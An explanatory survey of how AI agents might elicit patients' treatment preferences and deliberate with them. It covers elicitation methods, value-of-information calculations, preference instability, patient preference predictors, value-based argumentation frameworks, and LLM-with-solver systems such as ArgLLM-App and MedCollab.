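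Most of the system could stay the same if the patient chose how much weight to give longer life, independence and burden. The seven agents could score each treatment separately on these three criteria and explain where they disagree. The board's level of agreement could appear beside the result to indicate how reliable the scores are.

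## How can an agent find out what a person wants, and when should it ask?

A doctor who knows the disease and the evidence can still recommend the wrong treatment by misjudging what the patient wants. Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn (2012), in *Stop the silent misdiagnosis*, treat this as a kind of misdiagnosis. They imagine two women who have breast surgery. Linda, 58, has it because someone mixed up the biopsy results. She never had cancer, and the hospital opens an inquiry. Susan, 78, has cancer but also has heart failure. After her mastectomy she talks to a friend who chose hormone therapy instead, expecting to die of something else first, and realises that she would have preferred to avoid surgery too. The hospital doesn't investigate her case, because only Susan knows that anything went wrong.

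In a study that Mulley and colleagues cite, doctors believed that 71% of breast cancer patients rated keeping the breast as a top priority, but only 7% of patients did. Doctors also believed that 96% of patients considering chemotherapy gave top priority to living as long as possible, but only 59% did. In other studies, patients chose differently once they knew more. In a British trial, a decision aid and an interview about preferences lowered the rate of surgery for abnormal menstrual bleeding from 48% to 38%. In Toronto, a decision aid lowered the share of patients with stable angina who preferred surgery from 75% to 58%.

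The surveys show that doctors misjudge what patients want, and the trials suggest that patients' first preferences often rest on poor information. An agent could therefore record a patient's words perfectly and still act on a poorly informed preference. For this reason, Mulley and colleagues define a preference diagnosis as an inference about what the patient would choose if fully informed. That is a reasonable target, but it also gives a doctor or an agent some room to discount what the patient says.

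### Five ways to ask

Researchers have developed several methods of elicitation, and each produces a different kind of answer.

| Method | Sample question | What an answer gives |
|---|---|---|
| Standard gamble | You need daily help to wash and dress. An operation will either restore full health or kill you at once. What is the lowest chance of success you would accept? | An answer of 85% values life with daily help at 0.85, where death is 0 and full health is 1. |
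| Time trade-off | How many years in full health would be as good as ten years with daily help? | An answer of seven years values life with daily help at 0.70. |
| Swing weighting | Imagine the worst result on longer life, independence and burden. Which one would you most want to raise to its best level? If that improvement is worth 100, what are the other two worth? | Answers of 100 for independence, 60 for low burden and 40 for longer life give weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. |
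| Discrete choice experiment | Would you choose five years in a nursing home or two years at home? (Many similar questions follow.) | The weights that best fit the whole series of choices. |
| Open conversation | What do you most want to be able to do this year, and what would you refuse to go through for it? | Goals, limits and reasons in the person's own words. |

The standard gamble assumes that people value a gamble by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. If the patient is indifferent at 85%, life with daily help must be worth 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0, or 0.85. But many people give extra weight to certainty, and fear may lead them to give a small chance of dying tomorrow more weight than its probability. They then demand a very high chance of success before accepting the gamble, so the method overstates how good they find life with daily help.

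The time trade-off removes the gamble but treats every year as equally valuable. A mother who wants to see her daughter finish school in three years may refuse to give up any of those years but care much less about the next seven. Other people refuse on principle to trade away any time, which gives their present health a score of 1 however bad it is. So a patient whose health scores 0.85 by one method and 0.70 by the other hasn't necessarily contradicted herself, because her attitudes to risk and time affect the two scores differently.

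Swing weighting handles several goals at once. The sample answers add up to 200, and dividing each by 200 gives the patient's weights in the invented case. People easily forget the worst and best outcomes on each scale and rate how important independence is in general, even when the options hardly differ on it. Like any weighted total, the method also cannot represent an absolute refusal.

In a discrete choice experiment, people don't have to produce numbers at all. An analyst assumes that each feature of an option has a fixed weight and that

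ln(probability of choosing A / probability of choosing B) = the sum of weight × (A's level − B's level) over all features.

Suppose the weights that best fit one man's choices are 0.3 for each extra year of life and 1.2 for staying at home, so staying at home is worth four extra years to him. If he is offered five years in a nursing home or two years at home, the nursing home scores 3 × 0.3 − 1.2 = −0.3 relative to home, and the model predicts about a 43% chance that he chooses it. This prediction will be misleading if he follows a simpler rule, such as always rejecting the nursing home. Estimating the weights also requires many answers. Hanewinkel and colleagues asked each person six questions, which was enough to estimate group averages but is very little for one patient.

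Open conversation is the only one of the five methods that can easily turn up a goal nobody had listed. The man with back pain revealed his sibling's kidney cancer because his doctor asked about his fears. Mulley and colleagues advise doctors not to start from what they would choose for themselves or their own family, and to point out when a patient's choice seems inconsistent with her stated priorities. Conversation depends on people being able to put their wishes into words and on listeners not filling the gaps with their own wishes. The answers are also hard to turn into weights, since a patient who doesn't want to be a burden may be thinking of money, her daughter's time or her own pride.

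A questionnaire can combine several rough answers into an estimate of what a person wants. *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)* (2026) proposes estimating a patient's preference as a hidden variable, to guide choices such as whether to prescribe an opioid. The method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to estimate a student's ability from answers to questions of varying difficulty. Here, a patient's answers would be used to estimate how she weighs competing outcomes, without her having to name an exact trade-off. The method depends on the questions all measuring the same underlying preference.

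### When is a question worth asking?

Questions take time and can upset people, so an agent needs some way to decide which ones are worth asking. *What matters and influence resuscitation preference?* reports a test of a questionnaire on resuscitation among older emergency patients. Of 470 patients, 269 completed it. The most common reasons for declining were acute illness (38%) and mental distress (25%).

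To decide whether a question is worth asking, decision analysts compare the best choice they could make without the answer to the best choice they could make after each possible answer. Suppose the agent in the invented case thinks there is a 60% chance that the patient has the weights given for her in the example and a 40% chance that she has the doctor's weights instead. The expected total for watchful waiting is 0.6 × 74 + 0.4 × 46 = 62.8, compared with 62.1 for moderate treatment and 49.4 for intensive treatment. If the agent doesn't ask, it should therefore suggest watchful waiting.

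Suppose the patient could answer perfectly. There is a 60% chance that her answer would lead to watchful waiting, worth 74 to her, and a 40% chance that it would lead to intensive treatment, worth 65. The expected value is 0.6 × 74 + 0.4 × 65 = 70.4, so asking can improve the expected outcome by at most 70.4 − 62.8 = 7.6 points. If the interview would tire or distress her by more than that, measured on the same scale, the agent should not ask.

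Real answers are less reliable. If the answer matches her true weights only 80% of the time, the value of asking falls to about 3.6 points. When she answers like the doctor, there is still a 27% chance that she holds the patient's weights, so moderate treatment becomes the best choice because it does fairly well either way.

| What the agent believes | Expected total without asking | Expected total after asking | Value of asking |
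|---|---|---|---|
| 60% patient's weights, perfect answer | 62.8 | 70.4 | 7.6 |
| 60% patient's weights, answer right 80% of the time | 62.8 | 66.4 | 3.6 |
| 95% patient's weights, perfect answer | 72.6 | 73.6 | 1.0 |

The answers to some questions wouldn't change the choice. Asking whether she weights independence at 0.50 or 0.46, with the other weights shifting to match, would make the profile more precise but leave the choice the same, because watchful waiting stays ahead until her weights have moved 43% of the way to the doctor's. Asking how many months of life she would give up to stay at home is much more likely to affect the choice.

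The calculation has three weaknesses. It treats a point under one set of weights as equal to a point under the other, which is a convention. It relies on the agent's own estimate of 60%, so an overconfident agent will ask too little. It also counts only an answer's effect on the choice, while a patient may want a say even when the agent has guessed correctly. The calculation therefore seems better suited to choosing which questions to ask first than to deciding whether the patient should have a say.

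### How stable are the answers?

Studies of framing, the effect of wording on choice, cast doubt on our assumption so far that the patient has fixed weights a good question could reveal. In 1982 Barbara McNeil and her colleagues gave patients, doctors and students the same figures about surgery and radiation for lung cancer in two forms. Surgery offered better survival after five years, but some patients died during or soon after the operation. When the figures counted survivors (90 of 100 people live through surgery), 18% of participants chose radiation, compared with 44% when the figures counted deaths (10 of 100 die).

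Shahar cites this research to argue for adding a computer to the consultation, but software also has to choose a wording. It can show the figures both ways and check whether the person's answer changes. If it does, the software has at least learned that the preference depends on how the figures are presented.

Answers can also change when the wording stays the same. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people, in up to ten sessions over two weeks, which of two patients should get the only available kidney. In one hard pair, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependants and had waited three. The patients also differed in weight and ability to work, and answers split 53% to 47%. The 52 people in the larger study departed from their own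 usual answer 12% to 14% of the time on three such pairs, and 1% of the time or less on three easy pairs. Only five people were consistent on every repeated question.

Close choices explain the inconsistent answers better than carelessness does. Boerstler and colleagues estimated each person's weights from all their choices, and answers to the hard pairs were less stable when those weights gave the two patients similar scores. People also took longer over their unusual answers (13.7 seconds on average for the pair above, against 9.1 for their usual ones), which suggests that carelessness wasn't the main cause.

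A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found the same pattern in 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, they changed their answers to repeated questions between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the patients differed in more conflicting ways. Some people relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered most to them or because they were getting tired. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that the choices alone cannot show which.

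This instability also made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a separate model on each person's choices. The models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and estimated weights both shifted a lot than for the steadiest people. In three of four tests, the models also became less accurate as the number of questions since training increased.

These were laypeople making imaginary decisions about strangers, so patients may be more consistent about their own care. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a systematic review in which most patients kept the same end-of-life preferences over time and across changes in health, but about 30% changed them unpredictably. Other people have no settled preference to begin with. In the emergency department survey, 33% were uncertain whether they wanted resuscitation, while 28% definitely wanted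 it and 23% definitely did not.

An agent that stores a profile should therefore record, along with the weights, when the patient answered, how the question was worded and what she knew about the options. It should also record her reasons, because they help to show when an answer no longer holds. A patient who put independence first because she was caring for her husband may answer differently after his death. Mulley and colleagues suggest recording people's general priorities in their medical records but expect a serious diagnosis to change them, so a new diagnosis is an obvious time to ask again.

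Keswani and colleagues ask whether a system should follow a person's earlier preference, the later one, some combination or neither. If a patient has learned something between the two answers, the agent has more reason to follow the later one. That may not be true if she was exhausted when she gave it. If she can still speak, the agent can show her both answers and ask what changed, but it shouldn't keep asking until she gives the answer that fits its recommendation.

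Unstable preferences may do less harm than one would expect from the percentages. If a patient wavers because two options are almost equally good for her, she loses little by her own standards whichever she gets. Wavering matters much more when she does it because she doesn't know what a treatment involves, and then explaining the treatment would help more than repeating the question.

### Asking through a language model

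Language models can hold an open conversation and turn it into settings that a program can use. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) describes an experiment in which 15 people trained an agent to make decisions for them in advance care planning, the process of recording their wishes for a time when they can no longer express them. Over five rounds, they responded to medical scenarios, explained their reasoning and could adjust their stored preferences. Nine of them revised at least one preference. Preferences about lifestyle stayed the same, while goals of care and trade-offs involving pain and cost changed more.

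After the fourth scenario, one participant cut the settings for pain and cost from 5 to 1, explaining that resuscitation would be a "burdensome life-prolonging measure". Even people who rarely changed the settings explained which circumstances mattered to them. A choice experiment would not have recorded those explanations. Keswani and colleagues call for this kind of evidence because it can help separate a considered change from noise.

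Fifteen people are too few to show that the method elicits preferences better than a form does. The scenarios may also have helped create the preferences they were meant to reveal. This isn't necessarily bad, because people work out what they want partly by thinking through concrete cases. But when a language model writes the scenarios, its choice of details could push a patient toward one answer, and the profile would then record that answer as the patient's own view.

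A model can also try to infer preferences from a series of choices. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients, built from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each patient made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. After seeing 28 of the choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5% accuracy. In a separate experiment, its accuracy was 53% with 5 examples, barely better than chance, and 64% with 10, after which it levelled off.

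GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may learn faster, but the result suggests how much an agent might need to ask before its guesses become useful. GPT-4 did better when the two treatments differed more obviously, so its guesses were least reliable for close choices, where a patient might most want help.

### When the patient cannot answer

Some patients are unconscious or too ill to decide, and most people leave no written instructions. In many countries a relative or other surrogate must then use substituted judgment. As *Paediatric Preference Prediction* explains, this means working out what the patient would have decided and accepting that as the decision to follow.

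Surrogates often misjudge what patients want. *Research Advance Directives* cites a systematic review in which they mispredicted patients' treatment preferences in a third of cases, and another study in which 62.5% of surrogates' judgments reflected their own wishes for the patient. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) reports that surrogates' accuracy is only slightly better than chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically best. Many surrogates also find the responsibility very distressing.

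The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a patient preference predictor in 2014. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how it would work. A large survey would record people's age, education, religion, health, values and experiences, and the treatment they would want in various imaginary situations. A statistical model would then estimate what a patient with similar characteristics would probably choose. Rid and Wendler meant it to help surrogates, who could combine the estimate with what they knew about the patient.

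Critics object that even an accurate prediction of this kind can fail to respect the patient's autonomy. Suppose a young woman is in a persistent vegetative state and her family disagrees about whether to continue tube feeding. A predictor might indicate that most women of her age and background would refuse it. But she never based a decision on those statistics, and she may have had religious reasons to want the feeding continued.

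Earp and colleagues accept part of this objection and propose a personalised predictor. They would further train (fine-tune) a language model on material about one person, such as emails, medical records, social media posts, and answers to questionnaires and choice experiments. Developers could give medical material more influence than, say, a shopping history by training the model on it more times. The model would predict which treatment the patient would want, how strongly, and how she would want others to make the decision.

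This answers the complaint about group statistics better than it answers a second objection, that software cannot appreciate a patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that we don't require relatives to appreciate them either. If a husband correctly reports that his wife refused tube feeding in a recent conversation, doctors will accept his report even if he never understood why she refused. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the husband is reporting his wife's decision, while a model trained on her emails may be guessing about a question she never considered. The guess could still be useful.

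People may also object to the method itself. A patient might want her sister to decide for her, even if a prediction from the patient's old social media posts would be more accurate. Earp and colleagues would let people refuse the predictor or limit its sources while they still can. They also cite evidence that only 21.8% of patients still prioritize family involvement once they learn how often surrogates don't know what patients want, but for those patients accuracy isn't the main concern.

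Marchegiani argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) that personalised predictors of a patient's wishes are unnecessary if she left clear and relevant evidence, because her family and doctors can use it directly. If she left only restaurant reviews and holiday photographs, a model can infer little about her views on tube feeding. Some cases probably fall in between, where the evidence is relevant but spread over thousands of messages that nobody has time to read. Even then, a program that found the important passages and showed them to the family might be more useful than one that gave only a prediction.

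The first tests give modest support for prediction. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke and colleagues used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a large European survey of older people. They trained one model on demographic data, one on information likely to appear in medical records, and one on richer personal information. All three predicted whether a participant would want resuscitation more accurately than the participants' partners did, with accuracy of up to 70.6%.

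That figure should be compared with a baseline. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, 2023) reports a national survey of older Swiss adults in which 65.2% wanted resuscitation. If the people studied by Starke and colleagues were similar, a program that always answered yes would have been right about 65% of the time, and the best model would have been only 5 or 6 percentage points more accurate.

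Those answers may also be the wrong target. Only 9.3% of the people surveyed by Meier and colleagues correctly estimated a 70-year-old's chance of surviving resuscitation outside a hospital, and those who did were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse it. A model that learns to reproduce uninformed answers could therefore be accurate in a test and still make what Mulley and colleagues call a preference misdiagnosis. Agreeing to resuscitation also doesn't settle what treatment should follow. According to *Older adults’ medical preferences for the end of life*, most older Swiss adults wanted resuscitation but would forgo life-prolonging treatment if permanent mental incapacity was likely.

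The personalised language model has less evidence behind it. *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a page from the National University of Singapore's NUS Medicine, reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. That figure comes from the developers, and the proposers write in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) that they have not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. One of the proposers, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, also has a commercial interest, as he owns a company called Patient Preference Predictors, which he discloses in the study by Keswani and colleagues.

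Even better experiments will leave some doubt, because nobody can check a prediction with a patient who never regains the ability to decide, and the illness may have changed one who does. Researchers can ask healthy people about imaginary situations and compare their answers with the predictions, as Earp and colleagues recommend. They could also repeat the questions some weeks later, since we can hardly expect a predictor to match people's answers more reliably than the people themselves do.

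Earp and colleagues report a suggestion from other researchers that would avoid part of the problem. The predictor could draft an advance directive while the person is still well. She could then correct the draft, discuss it with her family and sign it, so that it records her own decision.

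## How can a person and an agent argue a choice through?

A patient needs to see the reasons behind a program's draft of her wishes if she wants to correct it, and the same is true of a table of scores. In the invented case, watchful waiting scores 80 for independence, a score that depends on a forecast that her illness will advance slowly. The table doesn't show the forecast, so she wouldn't know to question it. If the doctor instead says she should wait because she'll be able to go on living alone, she can ask how anyone knows that.

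*Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (Bench-Capon, 2003) gives the usual form of a reason for acting: a person should do something in certain circumstances because it would promote some good. An opponent can deny that the circumstances hold, that the action would promote the good, or that the good is worth promoting. An opponent can also argue that a different action would promote the same good or a better one.

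Suppose the patient replies that her illness is already too advanced for her to live alone much longer. If a scan confirms this, the doctor should withdraw the reason. The patient might instead reply that she would rather live to see her granddaughter marry, which outweighs the doctor's reason without contradicting it.

### Which arguments stand?

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, worked out which arguments a rational person could accept when several of them conflict. His argumentation framework has only two parts, a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which. It ignores what the arguments are about. Four definitions do the work:

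- A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks any member.
- An argument is *acceptable* with respect to a set if the set attacks everything that attacks the argument.
- A conflict-free set is *admissible* if all its members are acceptable with respect to it, which means that the set can answer every attack on them.
- An admissible set is a *preferred extension* if no larger admissible set contains it.

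Take two arguments from the invented case:

- *a*: She should have intensive treatment, because it offers her a longer life.
- *b*: She should choose watchful waiting, because it protects her independence.

Arguments *a* and *b* attack each other, since she can't do both. Each can answer the other's attack, so *a* alone is a preferred extension and so is *b* alone. Both positions are defensible, and the framework gives no reason to prefer either. Dung also defines a more cautious rule, which starts with the arguments that nothing attacks and repeatedly adds any arguments that the accepted ones defend. Here every argument is attacked, so the rule accepts neither *a* nor *b*.

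Bench-Capon breaks the tie by recording the value that each argument promotes and adding audiences, each of which is a ranking of the values. An argument *x* defeats an argument *y* for an audience if *x* attacks *y* and the audience does not rank *y*'s value above *x*'s. Otherwise the attack fails. The patient ranks independence above longer life, so *a*'s attack on *b* fails, *b*'s attack on *a* succeeds, and she accepts *b*. A doctor who ranks longer life first accepts *a*.

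Then the results of a new scan arrive, and the doctor adds a third argument:

- *c*: Without treatment, the disease will soon end her independence.

Argument *c* attacks *b*. *Value-based Argumentation* assigns factual arguments the value *truth* and requires every audience to rank truth first, which rules out wishful thinking. So *c*, a factual argument, defeats *b* however much the patient values independence. Nothing attacks *c*, so she accepts it. *b* was the only argument that defeated *a*, so *a* stands again. She now has reason to choose intensive treatment, although her values have not changed.

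The doctor also accepts *a* and *c*. Atkinson and Bench-Capon call an argument objectively acceptable if every audience accepts it, however that audience ranks the values. Before the scan, the patient and doctor disagreed because they ranked independence and longer life differently. They still do, but they now agree on the result because it no longer depends on that ranking. An agent that worked this out could avoid asking the patient which value she ranks higher.

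### The option nobody argued for

For this patient, though, intensive treatment is probably still the wrong choice. The three arguments leave out moderate treatment, so add one more:

- *d*: She should have moderate treatment, because it protects her independence better than intensive treatment does.

Argument *d* conflicts with both *a* and *b*. For the patient, *c* still rules out *b*. Because she ranks independence higher, *a*'s attack on *d* fails and *d*'s attack on *a* succeeds. Under the doctor's ranking, *a* defeats *d* instead, so the patient and doctor disagree again.

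| Arguments considered | Patient accepts | Doctor accepts |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b* | *b* (waiting) | *a* (intensive) |
| *a*, *b*, *c* | *a*, *c* (intensive) | *a*, *c* (intensive) |
| *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | *c*, *d* (moderate) | *a*, *c* (intensive) |

The scores support *d*. If the scan lowers watchful waiting's score for independence from 80 to 20, its total with the patient's weights falls from 74 to 44. Moderate treatment then leads with 62.5, and intensive treatment is still last with 39. Intensive treatment scores below watchful waiting because waiting keeps its perfect score for low burden, a factor missing from all four arguments. So a person and an agent can reason correctly from the arguments they have and still choose poorly because they lack an important one.

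Like strict priority, value-based argumentation ignores amounts. Before the scan, *b* and *d* would have attacked each other while appealing to the same value. Both attacks would have succeeded, leaving no way to choose between the two arguments, even though waiting scores clearly higher for independence.

In Bench-Capon's version, each argument promotes only one value. This weakens the case for moderate treatment, whose main strength is that it does fairly well on all three goals. *Preference based argumentation arguments supporting multiple values* generalises the theory so that one argument can promote several values.

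*c* is also treated as a fact, although it is a forecast. Atkinson and Bench-Capon justify ranking truth first by saying that there is only one actual world, which our beliefs about the present and past must match, but many possible futures. The doctor might be only 60% sure of *c*, but once the patient accepts it, it defeats *b* completely. She can resist only by finding an argument against *c*. If the radiologist discovered that the scan belonged to someone else, that new argument would defeat *c*, and *b* would stand again.

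When the agent knows how the patient ranks her values, it can usually compute the result easily. It deletes the attacks that fail under her ranking and works through the rest in a few steps, unless some arguments that share one value attack each other in a circle. When the agent doesn't know the ranking, checking whether any ranking would support an argument can take far longer. Three values have six possible rankings, but ten have more than 3.6 million. This hardly matters with only a few goals, so the main practical difficulty is getting the right arguments into the graph.

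### Who may open and close the discussion?

People usually bring up arguments one at a time, in reply to one another. *The eightfold way of deliberation dialogue* (McBurney, Hitchcock and Parsons, 2007) presented the first formal framework for deliberation dialogues, in which two or more participants try to agree on a course of action. McBurney and his colleagues designed the rules to suit software agents as well as people, and compared the rules with records of people deliberating.

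A blogger's notes on the paper, *39, The Eightfold Way of Deliberation Dialogue* (2008), list eight stages of deliberation: open, inform, propose, consider, revise, recommend, confirm and close. One participant opens the dialogue and the others enter it. They can make statements about actions, goals, constraints, perspectives, facts or evaluations. For example, a patient might open by asking what to do about her illness. She would then say that she wants to live alone (a goal) and has no one to drive her to hospital (a constraint). The doctor would report the scan results (a fact) and propose treatments. After they had compared and revised the proposals, one of them would recommend a treatment and the other would confirm it.

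Walton, Toniolo and Norman argue in *Dialectical Models of Deliberation, Problem Solving and Decision Making* that the options themselves may change during a deliberation. This makes deliberation different from persuasion, in which one side defends a fixed answer. In their example, Mary wants a Volvo because it is safe and Bob wants a Porsche because it is sporty. They then read in a buying guide that a Toyota Camry does well in crash tests and rarely needs repairs, so they now have three cars to discuss. Moderate treatment came into the invented case in much the same way, and an agent that could only argue for or against its original options would have missed it.

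Walton and colleagues also give a template for practical arguments, with critical questions for testing them. The questions include what other goals might conflict with the stated goal, what other actions would achieve it, whether the proposed action is possible in practice, and whether its side effects would outweigh the benefit. An agent could go through these questions before it recommends anything. Asking what else would protect the patient's independence should have led the agent to *d*.

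*Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) lists several open problems, including who should start a dialogue between a person and an agent, how the two should resolve disagreements, and when they should stop. *Shared decision-making and argumentation* (Pilgram, 2025) partly answers these questions for medicine. It compares shared decision-making with an ideal discussion in which both sides follow rules for resolving a disagreement reasonably. In that ideal, someone who can't answer the other side's case must stop disputing it. But a patient may find every argument for a treatment convincing and still refuse it, for example out of fear, because the final decision is hers.

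An agent therefore shouldn't treat winning the argument, or the person's silence, as consent. Pilgram explains that a medical professional has to discuss all the options even if the patient questions none of them, because the professional knows so much more. She also describes how a doctor can discourage objections by saying "we" when proposing a treatment, which suggests that several professionals agree and makes it unclear who must defend the proposal. Software that presents its own draft as what "clinicians recommend" could have the same effect.

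### Systems that people built by hand

In 2012, well before language models could write arguments, Anthony Hunter and Matthew Williams published a method for comparing medical treatments through argumentation. It turned the results of clinical trials into arguments that one treatment was better than another, then used preferences about the outcomes to help determine which arguments prevailed, so two patients with different preferences could get different answers from the same trials.

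Kristijonas Čyras and Tiago Oliveira later used argumentation to handle conflicting guidelines for patients with several illnesses. For example, a guideline for heart disease may recommend aspirin while one for stomach ulcers warns against it, though each is reasonable for a patient with only one of the illnesses. They represent the recommendations as arguments to make the conflict explicit, and the patient's condition and goals can help resolve it.

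Nadin Kökciyan and colleagues worked on a system to help stroke survivors look after their own health. Pilgram reports that their 2021 method can detect conflicts in a patient's reasoning, the patient's preferences and possible objections to a claim. Others applied argumentation to health coaching, where one person may hold both sides of an argument.

Vasileiou and colleagues explain that such methods had limited practical use because they often needed knowledge bases and rules that specialists wrote by hand for each field. For example, if a patient says she has no one to drive her to hospital, her remark has no effect on a system whose designers never thought of transport.

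### A model drafts and a solver decides

Language models can turn ordinary text into arguments without hand-written rules, but it is hard to tell how they reached a conclusion. Several recent systems therefore use a language model to draft the arguments and a separate program, called a solver, to compute which arguments to accept, or how strong each one is.

Gabriel Freedman and colleagues took this approach in 2025 with Argumentative LLMs (large language models). *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) turned them into a web application. A user enters a claim that calls for a yes or no. The model writes arguments for and against it and, if the user wants, arguments for and against those. It gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1 to represent its initial confidence in that argument. The solver then calculates the claim's final strength.

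One of the three formulas the application offers is called DF-QuAD. For a claim with one supporting and one attacking argument, it gives

final strength = base + (1 − base) × (support − attack) if the support is at least as strong, and

final strength = base − base × (attack − support) if the attack is stronger.

Suppose the claim that the patient should choose watchful waiting has a base score of 0.5. The model writes a supporting argument that waiting protects her independence, scored 0.8, and an attacking argument that it shortens her life, scored 0.6. The claim's final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.60. The doctor then adds *c*, scored 0.9, as an attack on the supporting argument. The supporting argument falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.08, and the claim falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.08) = 0.24. If the doctor doubts the scan and lowers *c* to 0.3, the claim rises to 0.48. Unlike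 Dung's framework, this framework can represent a forecast that is only partly convincing.

Users can change a score with a slider, add arguments, upload documents or type new information into a chat, and the application then recalculates the result. Dejl and colleagues report that, at checking whether claims are true, Argumentative LLMs are competitive with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step. This doesn't show that they are more accurate, so their main attraction is that people can inspect and correct the reasoning.

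The application fits a choice of treatment less well. It handles one yes-or-no decision at a time, so the patient would need a separate graph for each of her three options, and it could return a strong yes for two treatments that she can't combine. Its sliders also measure confidence in an argument. If she raises the score of the argument about independence, she may mean that she is more confident that waiting would protect her independence or that she cares about it more, and a doctor reading the graph needs to know which.

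*OMOUAI* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy tool that labels each argument as empirical (about how things are), predictive (about what a policy would cause) or normative (about what ought to happen). The tool scores empirical and predictive arguments by the evidence for them, and normative ones by how well they fit someone's values. In a clinic, these labels could help people separate the scan results, the forecast and the patient's priorities.

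In a paper for AAMAS 2026, a conference on autonomous agents, Vasileiou and colleagues propose agents that "reason with us". Their proposal extends the same division of work, in which the person sets the goals and values and the agent does the laborious job of connecting claims to evidence. Each argument would link to the passage of text it came from, so that a user could check it. In their medical example, a system recommends a drug because the patient's symptoms match a disease and the drug treats that disease. A physician adds that the patient has a contraindication, a condition that makes the drug unsafe. The solver applies this change throughout the graph, and the recommendation may switch to avoiding the drug.

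ArgMed-Agents, a 2024 system by Shengxin Hong and colleagues, covers part of this plan. It uses argumentation schemes, templates similar to the one Walton and colleagues use, to organise discussions among language models about clinical decisions. Vasileiou and colleagues want physicians to be able to challenge such arguments and have the system revise its recommendation. For example, a physician might answer a warning about a drug interaction by pointing out that the patient's genes make the interaction less risky.

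### A test on patient records

*MedCollab* (Zhan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the most detailed results for structured argument in medicine, although no person takes part in the discussion. A language model playing a general practitioner chooses up to five specialists from a pool of 23, all played by language models. Each specialist must state the clinical question, a possible diagnosis, an argument for it, evidence from the patient's record and supporting medical knowledge. A language model acting as verifier scores each diagnosis on its support in the record and in medical knowledge, its plausibility and its consistency. The system keeps diagnoses that score at least 0.7 and links them into chains, such as a broken rib that leads to bleeding in the chest and then to anaemia.

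In MedCollab, specialist agents whose arguments score badly lose influence in the next round. This rule seems better than the one in Han and colleagues' simulated tumour board, where an agent lost influence for each concern it raised. A MedCollab specialist that disagrees with everyone can keep its influence if the patient's record supports its argument.

| Share of main diagnoses that were correct | ClinicalBench (1,500 cases) | MIMIC-IV (983 cases) |
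|---|---|---|
| MedCollab | 76.9% | 57.7% |
| Best competing system | 68.7% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4o alone | 65.5% | 53.4% |
| MedCollab without the verifier's audit | 49.7% | 41.5% |
| MedCollab without disease chains | 52.9% | 40.2% |

MedCollab runs on GPT-4o, so the most informative comparison is with GPT-4o alone. The full system scores 11.4 percentage points higher on one set of cases and 4.3 higher on the other. But without either the audit or the disease chains, it scores well below GPT-4o alone. The structured discussion may do harm unless all the parts are present, or the reduced versions may have been weakened in some other way. Zhan and colleagues did not report a version that dropped only the argument format, so it is unknown how much of the gain comes from that format.

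The results for treatment are weaker. Zhan and colleagues scored how well the medical content of the system's treatment plans matched that of reference plans. On ClinicalBench, the full system scored 37.6 out of 100, against 37.5 without the audit and 37.0 without the chains. The audit and the chains helped with diagnosis but made hardly any difference to the plans, where a patient's goals would matter most. Attention to those goals could have raised the score only if the reference plan happened to reflect them.

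### Can a person check the draft?

A solver guarantees that the result follows from the arguments and scores in the graph, but not that the arguments are true or the scores sensible. In Pilgram's extreme example from human discussion, two people who both believe that vaccines cause autism could agree to refuse vaccination without breaking any rule of reasonable argument. A patient and an agent could likewise follow every rule and still base their decision on a shared false belief about resuscitation.

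Dejl and colleagues describe the explanations in their application as faithful. This is correct for the solver, because the graph shows exactly how it computed the final number. The graph doesn't show why the language model wrote these arguments and not others, or why it scored one at 0.8. If training has made a model favor aggressive treatment, that bias could affect both the arguments and their scores, and the solver would carry it into the result. In OMOUAI, users can bring in a simulated devil's advocate, which only attacks. It might find some of the missing objections, though it may share the blind spots of the model that plays it.

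Asking for equal numbers of arguments on both sides, as ArgLLM-App does for every argument it expands, won't reliably prevent one-sidedness either. It is a fair start when the choice is among reasonable treatments. But the case for the cheap blood test that could save a man with giant cell arteritis from blindness is one-sided, and equal numbers of arguments would make it look evenly matched, at least until someone looked at the scores.

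Checking arguments takes time, and consultations are already short. With two layers, ArgLLM-App produces a graph of seven arguments at its smallest setting, including the claim, and 73 (1 + 8 + 64) at its largest, which has four arguments for and four against each one. Dejl and colleagues stop at two layers to avoid overloading users, but a sick person is unlikely to read 73 arguments, and a doctor with a few minutes won't. An agent could show only the arguments whose removal would change the recommendation. In the example with *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the patient would need to see *c* and *d*.

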